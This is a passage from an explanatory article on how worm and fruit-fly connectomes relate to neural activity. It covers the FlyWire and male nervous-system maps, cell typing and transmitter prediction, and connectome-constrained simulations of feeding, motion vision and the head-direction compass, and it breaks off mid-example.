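A month before it released this comparison, Leifer's laboratory had posted another result, which seemed to point the other way. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Matthew Creamer, Leifer and Jonathan Pillow fitted a new model to the stimulation recordings. It was a linear dynamical system, a type of model that is usually written like this:

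x(t + 1) = Wx(t) + Bu(t) + noise

As in the equations of Yan and colleagues, x lists the neurons' activity, u is the outside signal and B marks the neurons that receive it. The matrix W gives each neuron's effect on every other neuron from one moment to the next, and the noise covers changes the model does not explain. The researchers set the effect between two neurons to zero where the connectome has no synapse, and estimated the sign and strength of the remaining connections from the recordings.

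The researchers then stimulated neurons in the model and compared its responses with those of worms not used to train it. The model's responses matched the worms' 92% as well as one set of worm measurements matched another. The model also predicted responses in neurons that had no synapse from the stimulated cell, by passing signals through other neurons.

With so many adjustable strengths, a model might be able to fit the recordings whatever its wiring. To check, Creamer and colleagues scrambled the connectome, keeping the same number of connections, and fitted the model again. It did much worse, which is good evidence that the real arrangement of synapses matters. Adding connections that were not in the connectome did not improve the predictions. Researchers who study the fly use similar tests with scrambled wiring.

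This result and Dvali's can both be true, as a small example shows. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a strength of 0.5, neuron 2 excites neuron 3 with a strength of 0.4, and each neuron stays active for one time step. If an experimenter raises neuron 1's activity to 1, neuron 2's activity rises to 0.5, and then neuron 3's rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Neurons 1 and 3 are therefore functionally connected even though there is no synapse between them.

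If neuron 2 instead inhibits neuron 3 with a strength of −0.4, and neuron 1 also excites neuron 3 directly with a strength of 0.2, then stimulating neuron 1 makes neuron 3 rise to 0.2 and then fall to −0.2. Its average response is zero, so a map of average responses, like the atlas, would show no functional connection despite the synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 3. In both examples the wiring fully determines the signals, but a table of functional connections looks quite different from a table of synapses. Dvali and colleagues compared two such tables, while Creamer and colleagues tested whether a model could derive one from the other.

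The new model is harder to reconcile with the team's 2023 attempt, which also fitted the signs and strengths while allowing only real connections, but agreed poorly with the measurements. The two models made different assumptions about how neurons behave, and the researchers judged them by different standards. The R² used in 2023 penalized a model for any variation it missed in the measured responses, including variation that no model could have predicted. The atlas contains a lot of this, since the same stimulation could produce a response in one trial and none in the next, and sometimes even a response of the opposite sign. The 92% figure allows for this variation, so it does not mean that the model can predict 92% of what a worm's brain does. For example, if one set of measurements predicted another with a correlation of only 0.5, a model that did 92% as well would have a correlation of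 0.46.

The results also leave open how much of the worm's signaling is extrasynaptic. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", and his view is supported by the finding that extra connections did not improve the model. Creamer added that extrasynaptic signals could still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms may have hidden some of them. A model without peptides may also reproduce the effect of a peptide signal through a chain of synapses, because the worm's wiring offers so many possible routes. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the work, thought it could be a significant advance but said that "only the model knows" where the causal links lie. He suggested testing the model on a part of the nervous system that is already fairly well understood,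 such as the sensory circuits.

Neither result has displaced the other. Dvali's paper appeared in *PRX Life* in September 2025, and Leifer presented the mismatch again in a later talk, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*. In 2026 Sar and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behavior was still unresolved.

### What simulations still need

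The new model needed the connectome, but it also needed recordings from stimulated worms to learn what each connection does. Other simulations have similar requirements. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, each of the main neurons follows the equation

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ)

The left side is how fast the activity of neuron i changes, scaled by a time constant τ. The term with W is the current through gap junctions, which depends on the difference in activity between the two cells, and β sets its overall size. The term with A is the input from chemical synapses, where σ replaces negative activity in the sending neuron with zero. The connectome shows which entries of W and A can be nonzero. The remaining term, f, is what the neuron would do without input, and the researchers had to base it on recordings.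 They also used recordings from real worms for the activity of the neurons that feed into this circuit, so the model does not generate that activity.

To simulate the entire worm, as Haspel, Boyden and colleagues propose, researchers would have to measure how every neuron's output depends on its inputs. Stimulating neurons one at a time cannot fully show this, because two weak inputs may have no effect separately but activate a neuron when they arrive together. Randi and colleagues wrote that researchers would need to stimulate several neurons at once to find such effects.

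Measurements averaged over many trials can also hide changes within a trial. *C. elegans* can learn in about a minute, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025), so a fixed map of average responses cannot explain how its behavior changes over seconds or minutes. Leifer's group wants to find out how signaling changes when a worm is hungry or aroused and plans to use optical sensors to track peptides after stimulating a neuron.

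Researchers also need to make these measurements in healthier, moving worms. The engineered strain crawled at an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the team kept it from crawling at all while recording for the atlas. Some of the recorded connections may work differently in a normal worm, and other connections may be active only while the worm is moving.

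## Mapping the fly: from the larva in 2023 to the male nervous system in 2026

An adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and it can learn, court, fight and find its way over long distances. Biologists had genetic tools for switching many of the fly's neurons on and off, but until 2023 they had no map of how the neurons in a whole fly brain connect.

### Four maps

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped the brain of a fly larva, which is small enough for people to trace with some help from software. They chose a larva in its first stage, when it can already form short- and long-term memories. Their map has 3,016 neurons, including 480 that bring signals into the brain, and about 548,000 synapses. Earlier studies had traced half of the neurons.

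Mapping the adult brain took a much larger group. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of a female's brain made with FlyWire, an online platform where hundreds of scientists and volunteers corrected the same reconstruction. A June 2023 preprint by Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 127,978 neurons, excluding about 8,000 of the eyes' light-sensing cells. The final version has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the visual system.

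The FlyWire map ends at the neck. The motor neurons for the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so nobody could use this map to trace a path from eye to leg. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the about 160,000 neurons in another female's brain and nerve cord. They used synapse counts to calculate how strongly each neuron might influence every other. Most groups of motor neurons and other output cells received their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, which suggests that much of the fly's control is local. The calculation ignores whether synapses excite or inhibit, and Bates and colleagues warn that it cannot replace experiments.

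In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the largest map, of a male's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map has 166,700 neurons and, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, 124 million synaptic connections.

| Map | Neurons | Cell types | Detected synapses with both neurons identified |
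|---|---|---|---|
| Larval brain, 2023 | 3,016 | 93, based on connections alone | No comparable figure; 75% of synaptic sites linked to a neuron |
| Female brain, 2024 | 139,255 | More than 8,400 | About 42% |
| Female brain and nerve cord, 2026 | About 160,000 | Mostly matched to types in earlier maps | 18% |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 11,710 | About 40% |

### Software and proofreaders

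All three adult maps began with automatic segmentation. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes flood-filling networks, artificial neural networks developed at Google that start from a single pixel and find every other pixel in the same object. FlyWire used an older kind of network that detects the boundaries between cells and needs less computing power.

People then had to correct the results. FlyWire's proofreaders included biologists, paid teams and volunteers, some of them top players of Eyewire's online tracing game. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that this took about 33 person-years, or roughly 4,200 neurons per person-year. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the male map took 44 person-years, which works out at about 3,800 neurons per person-year. The partial brain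 map that Janelia finished in 2020 averaged only about 500. Better software probably explains much of the improvement, but the newer maps also include the whole visual system, whose neurons are on average only a third as long as those in the central brain.

As a check, FlyWire's proofreaders went over 826 neurons again. The earlier reconstruction scored 99.2% against the new one, measured by volume. Missing twigs lower this score less than missing thick branches do, even though a neuron receives most of its synapses on its twigs. The proofreaders had concentrated on the main branches and added twigs only if they came across them or someone looked for them. As a result, 94% of the sending sites that the software detected belong to an identified neuron, but only 45% of the receiving sites do. Raising 45% to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 fragments.

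A map can therefore include essentially every neuron and still lack more than half of the synapses. Strong connections usually still appear, because two strongly connected neurons tend to meet at several places. Suppose each synapse has a 42% chance of appearing in the map, independently of the others. The chance that a connection with ten synapses is missing is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%, whereas a connection with one synapse is missing 58% of the time. The connection with ten would still look weaker than it is, with about four synapses on average. The real chances also vary, since some regions are harder to trace than others and the software is worse at detecting the synapses of sensory neurons.

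The software also reports some synapses that don't exist. To exclude these, Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected only if the map shows at least five synapses between them. This leaves about 2.7 million connections.

The microscope images of the whole brain also turned out to be mirror-reversed. Several members of the FlyWire group had noticed that neurons in a naturally lopsided structure were on the wrong side. The group corrected the labels but could not easily flip the images.

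### Cell types and transmitters

Neuron number varies more among flies than among worms. The male's visual system has about 900 columns, the repeating units that process input from the facets of the eye, while the FlyWire female's has about 800. Researchers therefore compare flies by cell type, a group of neurons with similar shapes and connections. They can then link a neuron's place in the map to experiments on the same type in other flies.

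Philipp Schlegel and colleagues defined the cell types for the FlyWire map in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing quantifies circuit stereotypy in Drosophila* (2024), starting from those proposed for the partial map of 2020. They had to revise over 44% of the earlier types. When Berg and colleagues later matched FlyWire to the male map, they revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, so the definitions seem to be becoming more stable.

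The fly maps also include a predicted transmitter for most neurons. Nils Eckstein and colleagues developed the software in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024). It uses the image of a synapse to predict which of six transmitters the cell releases there: acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine. Dorkenwald and colleagues combined the predictions for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses to assign it a single transmitter. To infer whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets, they generally assumed that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit.

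Each step can introduce errors. The predictions seem highly accurate overall but can be wrong for a particular synapse, and some fly neurons release more than one transmitter. The last step doesn't account for receptors, so it would fail for a neuron like the worm's AWC.

Inferring the sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can turn a list of connections into a hypothesis about behavior. Besides its two large eyes, a fly has three simple eyes, or ocelli, on top of its head. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the paths from the ocelli to neurons that descend to the nerve cord. Many cells on these paths receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and a closely matched amount of excitation from the one on the other side. Without the signs, these two inputs would look alike. With them, the wiring implies that a difference in brightness between the two sides should activate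 the cells. The researchers suggest that this makes the fly roll its head and body to point the ocelli toward the light, which still needs to be tested by experiment.

### Gaps in the fly maps

Unlike the worm's maps, the fly maps leave out gap junctions, because identifying them would require sharper images. Their synapse counts are also an uncertain guide to the strength of a connection. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so two inputs with equal counts may have very different effects.

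Bates and colleagues identified many of the cells that release hormones and peptides, and matched many of them to their peptides. But the maps still lack the receptors, each neuron's excitability and the animal's state, so simulations built on them have to assume these or take them from other experiments.

### How far flies agree

Schlegel and colleagues compared the FlyWire brain with the partial map, which came from a different female. The numbers of neurons in each type and the strong connections largely agreed. The two brains differed about as much as the two halves of one brain, so researchers can estimate how much individuals vary by comparing the left and right sides of a single fly's brain. The main neurons of the mushroom body, the learning center, varied more.

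Weak connections are much less consistent. In the larva, two-thirds of all connections had only one or two synapses, and most of these did not appear on both sides of the brain. More than 80% of connections with at least five synapses appeared on both sides, as did more than 95% of those with at least ten. Winding and colleagues could not tell how many mismatches were tracing errors rather than real differences in development. Weak connections also varied most among the eight worm brains that Witvliet and colleagues compared.

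In another test, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) matched about 13,000 neurons in a female nerve cord to types in two male ones, using only the pattern of connections and not the neurons' shapes (*Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*). This would hardly be possible if each fly had its own wiring plan.

Differences between maps can also come from how researchers made them. In a 2025 preprint of their study, Berg and colleagues describe an apparent sex difference in the smell system that very likely came from differences in imaging and segmentation. The male's projection neurons, which carry smell signals deeper into the brain, seemed to receive more of their input from sensory neurons than the FlyWire female's did, but the female in the partial map resembled the male.

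The team had a similar problem when it compared connections across the whole brain. It first discarded connections too weak to compare, which reduced the number between cell types from 3.74 million to 721,000. Even then, 11% of the connections between types that looked the same in both sexes appeared to differ significantly. After reviewing the 500 types involved most often, the researchers attributed most of these differences to segmentation errors or inconsistent definitions of types, and excluded all of them. Their estimate of sex differences is therefore conservative, but it depends on expert judgment as well as statistics.

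### One song, two responses

Berg and colleagues' final comparison of the male and female brains found 8,069 cell types that looked the same in both. Another 138 had different shapes in the two sexes, 289 occurred only in males and 71 only in females. These differences are mostly in regions that combine information, while the sensory and motor neurons differ little between the sexes.

More neurons differ between the sexes in their connections than in their shape, because a neuron found in both sexes may connect to a partner found in only one. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that wiring differs for 12% of neurons in the male brain and 4% in the female. The preprint reported 18% and 8%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

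Courtship song shows how such differences might matter. A male fly sings by vibrating a wing. A receptive female responds by slowing down and opening the plate that covers her vagina, while other males that hear the song become aroused and start courting. In females, neurons called vpoEN respond to the song and excite vpoDN, the neurons that open the plate.

Berg and colleagues found vpoEN in the male too, with no clear difference in shape. Males have no vpoDN, and one of vpoEN's strongest targets in them is a type of P1 neuron, a male-only class that promotes courtship and aggression. The same sensory signal thus seems to reach a neuron for accepting a mate in females and a neuron for pursuing one in males. Experiments support this account in females, but Berg and colleagues inferred the male part from the wiring and did not test it.

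The map also suggests a possible explanation for how the male responds to song. Earlier work had suggested that another male-only neuron, vPN1, responds to song and excites P1, but the transmitter software predicts that vPN1 releases GABA, which should inhibit its targets. In the map, vPN1 connects to a male-only type of mAL neuron that inhibits P1. By inhibiting mAL, vPN1 could reduce the inhibition of P1. This explanation depends on predictions about which neurons excite or inhibit their targets, as well as on the connections.

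Some sex differences in the brain don't involve wiring. Earlier recordings showed that the cell type LHPV6q1 fires spontaneously at different rates in males and females, but Berg and colleagues found no difference in its connections. More than 1,500 other neurons in the male have active genes that control sexual development, yet do not differ in shape between the sexes. The gene data are incomplete, but Berg and colleagues suggest that in some of these cells the genes may change something other than the wiring.

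## Predicting fly neurons and behavior from the map

Berg and colleagues explained the male's response to song by following a handful of connections and reasoning about each one. That method fails once the paths branch and rejoin, so several groups have turned the fly maps into simulations. The simulations provide the best evidence so far that wiring predicts what neurons do, because biologists can test the predictions in living flies, often one cell type at a time.

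### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated all 127,400 neurons in an early release of the FlyWire map. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that fires spikes. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back toward its resting level. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to rest. In symbols:

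dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and g is the combined effect of recent input. T and τ, which are 20 and 5 milliseconds, set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. Whenever neuron j fires, g in each target neuron i jumps, after a short delay, by

w = (synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The synapse count comes from the map. The sign depends on the predicted transmitter and is −1 for GABA and glutamate and +1 for everything else. The last number is the same for every synapse in the brain. It was the only constant the researchers adjusted, and they took the others from earlier studies.

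The threshold is −45 millivolts, 7 above rest. One spike arriving through ten synapses raises g by 2.75 millivolts, but g decays before the voltage fully responds, so the voltage rises by only about 0.4. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a simulated neuron usually fires only when many spikes reach it close together.

The simulation leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and the shapes of the cells, and it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. No neuron fires until the researchers stimulate one.

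### Feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues first studied feeding, because the map contains the whole path from the taste neurons to the motor neurons. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, the rostrum. The researchers set their model's one adjustable number so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to simulated sugar is therefore weak evidence for the model, but this setting did not determine which other neurons would take part.

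To find these, the researchers simulated two standard experiments. They activated cell types one at a time to see whether MN9 fired, and they silenced neurons one at a time to see whether MN9's response to a taste dropped by at least 20%. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen's test of understanding requires predictions of this kind. Shiu and colleagues then compared the predictions with earlier experiments and with new ones, in which they used light to activate or silence the same cell types in real flies.

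| Cell types tested | What the model had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding | That each responds to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten | That activating each makes MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Five of the ten that flies need for feeding on sugar | That silencing each weakens MN9's response | 3 of 5 |
| 106 from the feeding region of the brain | Whether activating each lifts the rostrum | 101 of 106 |
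| Six that the model marked as necessary for the response to water | That silencing each reduces the response | 5 of 6 |
| Five that the model marked as unnecessary for it | That silencing each has no significant effect | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Most of these predictions were yes-or-no. For the 106 cell types, the prediction counted as yes if MN9 fired at all in the model, and the experimental result counted as yes if any of about ten flies lifted the rostrum. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the simulated firing rates to be accurate, and they compared only broad differences between conditions.

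The 91% also depends heavily on the set of 106 cell types. Without it, the model's overall accuracy was 84%. Only 14 of the 106 made real flies lift the rostrum, so someone who answered no every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The model predicted that 11 cell types would cause the movement, and 10 of them did, which is better evidence of its skill.

Some correct predictions contradicted what biologists believed. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to it. In the simulation, these neurons instead inhibited MN9. The inhibition was too weak to cancel a strong sugar signal, although bitter-sensing neurons could do so. Real flies behaved the same way. When researchers activated the Ir94e neurons with light, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but flies still responded to a strong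 solution. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

The simulation also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share more than half of their neurons. This suggested that sugar-sensing neurons might help flies respond to plain water, and silencing those neurons reduced that response.

As a second test, the team simulated the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when something moves them. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which can trigger grooming. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto it and JO-F makes 78, so from the counts alone one would probably expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation only JO-CE did so strongly, and calcium imaging in real flies gave the same result. This is likely because JO-F also connects to three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced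 all three in the simulation, JO-F activated aBN1, but they did not test this in flies.

### Where the simulation went wrong

Two of the errors follow from things the model leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom appears to inhibit a second inhibitory neuron, Scapula, and so may release the feeding circuit from inhibition. The model cannot reproduce this because its Scapula neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. For the same reason, the model would miss the kind of disinhibition that Berg and colleagues proposed for the male's response to song, unless other input first made the inhibitory neuron fire.

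The other cell type, Usnea, has strong effects on feeding in real flies but almost none in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through a neuropeptide. In Usnea alone, they reduced the activity of a gene that fly cells need to process peptides. This impaired feeding much as silencing Usnea does.

Whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory mattered more than their exact strength. The model was still 88% accurate with every synapse made 30% stronger, and 85% accurate with every synapse made 30% weaker. But when the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the rate of false positives among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate can be excitatory or inhibitory in flies, and nobody can yet tell which it is for every connection in the brain.

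Feeding and grooming also suit this type of model because both are quick responses with known inputs and outputs. Hunger acts largely on the sugar-sensing neurons, whose firing the researchers set by hand, so the simulation did not have to represent hunger. A behavior that depends on signals circulating within the brain for minutes, like the worm's roaming and dwelling, would be a much harder test.

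### Training a model to see motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did not assume that all synapses are equally strong. They left the strengths unknown and used the job of the circuit to estimate them. Their model, called flyvis, covers 64 cell types in the parts of the visual system that detect motion. Each simulated neuron follows the equation

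τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ σᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, Rᵢ its resting level and τᵢ its time constant. Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j, σᵢⱼ is their sign, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of a single synapse. The function f turns negative values into zero, and eᵢ is the light falling on the neuron, which is zero except in the light-sensing cells. The researchers took N from the map and worked out most of the signs from gene expression, but they had to find τ, R and α by training the model.

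This was manageable because the columns of the fly's eye repeat. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share the same τ and R, and that all connections between the same two types share one α. The model therefore had only 734 adjustable numbers for its 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. If every neuron could have connected to every other with any strength, there would have been about 2.2 billion.

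The researchers trained the model to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of a picture was moving, using clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, shown at roughly the resolution of a fly's eye. A small additional network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the simulated neurons had to make that comparison. Training adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error, much as engineers train a language model, and used no recordings from flies.

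The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Biologists had already established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the ten versions was correct for all 32, while guessing would get about half right. The best version got 30 right. The models also identified the fly's main motion detectors, T4, which responds to moving bright edges, and T5, which responds to moving dark ones. They correctly predicted that the cells that feed into T4 and T5 are insensitive to direction.

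The trained model also gives an account of how T4 works. One subtype, T4c, responds most strongly to upward motion. The cells Mi1 and Tm3 excite it quickly from the center of its receptive field, while Mi4 inhibits it from above, with a delay. An edge moving up passes the center first, so T4c can respond before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down passes Mi4's position first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Electrical recordings from T4 had already shown this combination of fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

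### Equally good solutions with opposite answers

The 50 versions had the same wiring and learned the same task, but their solutions differed. Lappalainen and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how T4c responded to the film. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the error was less than half a percent higher in the group with T4c reversed than in the correct one.

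The difference came from Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. In the backward models these responses were swapped, so a bright edge triggered inhibition from the wrong side. Training could not rule this out because the additional network could learn to read a downward signal from T4c as easily as an upward one. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, cites these nearly equal errors as a reason not to infer a mechanism from a task score.

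In the versions of the model where T4c prefers upward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 also have the right preferences. A recording from T4c would therefore have been enough to determine what Mi4 and Mi9 prefer.

Lappalainen and colleagues also removed information from the model to see which predictions got worse. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but they predicted sensitivity to direction poorly without training. Predictions of light or dark preference depended on knowing the signs of the connections. Trained models without synapse counts could still predict which cells were sensitive to direction, but not which direction each preferred. Zimmer's group had found synapse counts uninformative in the worm, so their value may depend on the circuit and on what researchers want to predict.

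The model can be this simple because it treats all cells of a type as identical. Wernet and Silies (2026), in *Imprecision in Vision*, point out that the newer maps contradict this assumption, showing that cells of the same visual type differ in how many partners they have, which cells those are, and how many synapses they share with each. A model of average columns may still predict average responses well, and most of the 26 studies report average responses.

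### Cells that nobody had recorded

Most of these tests used cells that biologists already understood. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, made the same point about connectome-based models in general in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Flyvis does make predictions about unstudied cells. For example, it predicts that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion by a route separate from T4 and T5. Jakob Macke, one of the model's creators, called this an empirical question.

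Researchers can also make such predictions without a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly map to predict, from the arrangement of their inputs, that six cell types in the visual system respond to the orientation of lines and edges. He left the test to physiologists.

The review *Connectomes: a re-emerging hub dataset for neuroscience* (2026) describes LT52, a type of visual neuron that biologists first noticed in the whole-brain map. They traced its inputs to position sensors in the front legs and to LC10, a type of cell that tracks moving objects. LT52 uses glutamate and is positioned to inhibit both LC10 and the neurons that steer the fly. This wiring suggested that LT52 keeps a grooming fly from turning toward its own leg as if it were something to follow. In recordings from living flies, LT52 responded strongly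 to signals about the fly's own movement and more weakly to elongated shapes, as its inputs had implied. Those responses fit the proposed function, but a more direct test would be to silence LT52 and see whether grooming flies start chasing their legs.

### A compass in the shape of a ring

A fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. The neurons responsible send fibers into a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. At any moment only the neurons in one part of the ring are active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

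Long before anyone mapped the fly's brain, theorists had described such a circuit, called a ring attractor, to explain neurons in rats that signal head direction. Each neuron in the ring excites its neighbors and, through inhibitory cells, suppresses the neurons farther away. Activity at one point therefore sustains itself and shuts down activity elsewhere, leaving a single bump. To move the bump, the circuit needs two more sets of neurons that copy it and send it back slightly shifted, one set clockwise and the other counterclockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump along. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) reports that the fly's recorded activity and wiring match this design.

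A more detailed reconstruction, *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*, found the core parts of a ring attractor in the fly and features that the theory had not predicted. Even with the map, researchers still disagreed about which cells supply the inhibition, according to *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023).

The uneven synapse counts in the map also gave reason to doubt that the real wiring could work this way. A compass has to hold the bump equally well at every position. If the connections in one part of the ring are a little stronger, the bump drifts there and stays. In theory, preventing this requires finely tuned connections.

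In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) tested whether the uneven wiring could still work as a compass. They kept the measured connections and estimated only the properties that the map lacks, such as how easily a neuron fires and how fast it responds. They gave each cell type one set of values instead of tuning every neuron, so they could not correct the irregularities one at a time. The resulting network held a stable bump of activity and moved it correctly over a range of turning speeds. The wiring can support a compass with little tuning, but the researchers chose the values to make it work, and other values might not.

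Errors in the map are also a concern for such a delicate circuit. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that two reconstructions of this circuit can differ about as much as the circuits of two flies do, and that these differences can make a trained model fail.

For both the fly's compass and its motion detectors, theorists or physiologists already knew what the circuit computes, and modelers used that knowledge to estimate what the map leaves out. They have no such knowledge for most of the fly's brain.

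### Predictions compared with new recordings

*Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in *Nature Methods*, concluded that researchers can already use the fly maps to predict function from structure. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford University tested which functions they could predict in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025). They showed flies flickering screens and random patterns of blue and ultraviolet light while recording from about 500 cells by calcium imaging. They identified 43 cell types and compared each type's responses with predictions from the connectome.

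Some predictions were accurate, including those for orientation, which Seung had tried to predict. Others were surprisingly poor. The recordings did not support the assumption, made in many models, that a neuron with wider branches responds to a larger part of the scene. This assumption seems almost unavoidable in an eye laid out in columns, but a wide neuron can receive synapses across its whole width and still respond mainly to those in the middle.

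Currier and Clandinin also found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. "Similar connectivity does not allow you to predict similarities in function," Currier told The Transmitter. This is a problem for biologists, who often infer the function of an unstudied neuron from its resemblance to a known one on the map.

A neuron's few strong inputs affected its responses more than their share of the synapses would suggest, and they tended to respond to similar things. Shiu's simulation and flyvis both make a connection's effect proportional to its synapse count, at least among connections between the same types of cells. They may therefore give too much weight to the many weak inputs, and correcting this might improve their predictions. The disproportionate effect of strong inputs also makes the gaps in the fly maps less harmful, since strong connections are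 the least likely to be missing.

Clandinin thinks connectome-based simulations can give a sketch of what a brain area does but are unreliable for individual cell types. He compared them to a pointillist painting, where the picture disappears when you look at a single dot. His view seems too pessimistic for T4, where flyvis got many details right, and for the feeding circuit, where Shiu and colleagues predicted the effects of single cell types. But both groups chose circuits that biologists already knew well, while Currier and Clandinin measured a broader sample.

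Benjamin Cowley, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, modeled part of the fly's visual system before the whole-brain map existed. His team silenced different sets of neurons in courting males, recorded how their behavior changed, and trained an artificial network to reproduce the changes. The map later confirmed some of the network's predictions. Cowley told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match an animal's behavior or recorded activity. However, an unconstrained model may match the data better simply because it has more freedom, and it may still get the mechanism wrong.

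### How a few recordings narrow the possibilities

Lappalainen and colleagues had suggested that wiring was so informative in the visual system because most pairs of neurons there have no connection, which leaves a modeler fewer connection strengths to estimate. They tested the idea with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they trained a second one with the same pattern of connections on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. If the second network also started with rough estimates of the first network's connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

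Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reached a less encouraging result for recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back to the neurons that sent them. Their method has four steps:

1. They take one network, the teacher, to stand for a real brain. They know everything about it, including properties that a connectome omits, such as how readily each neuron responds.
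2. They give a second network, the student, exactly the same connections but different values for the omitted properties. The student is like a simulation built from a perfect map.
3. They train the student by adjusting only those properties until it performs the teacher's task, then compare the activity of the two networks neuron by neuron. The activity often differs, even though the wiring and the behavior are the same.
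4. They train the student again, this time to match the teacher's activity in a small subset of neurons as well. The activity of the other neurons, which the student never saw, can then match too.

A network of four neurons illustrates both results. Suppose neuron A excites B and C, which both excite D. Every connection has a strength of 1, but B and C each multiply their input by a gain that the map does not show. In the teacher, the gains are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. When A's activity is 1, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.2, so D's is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A student with the same wiring but gains of 0.3 and 0.7 also gives D an activity of 1, even though its activities for B and C are wrong.

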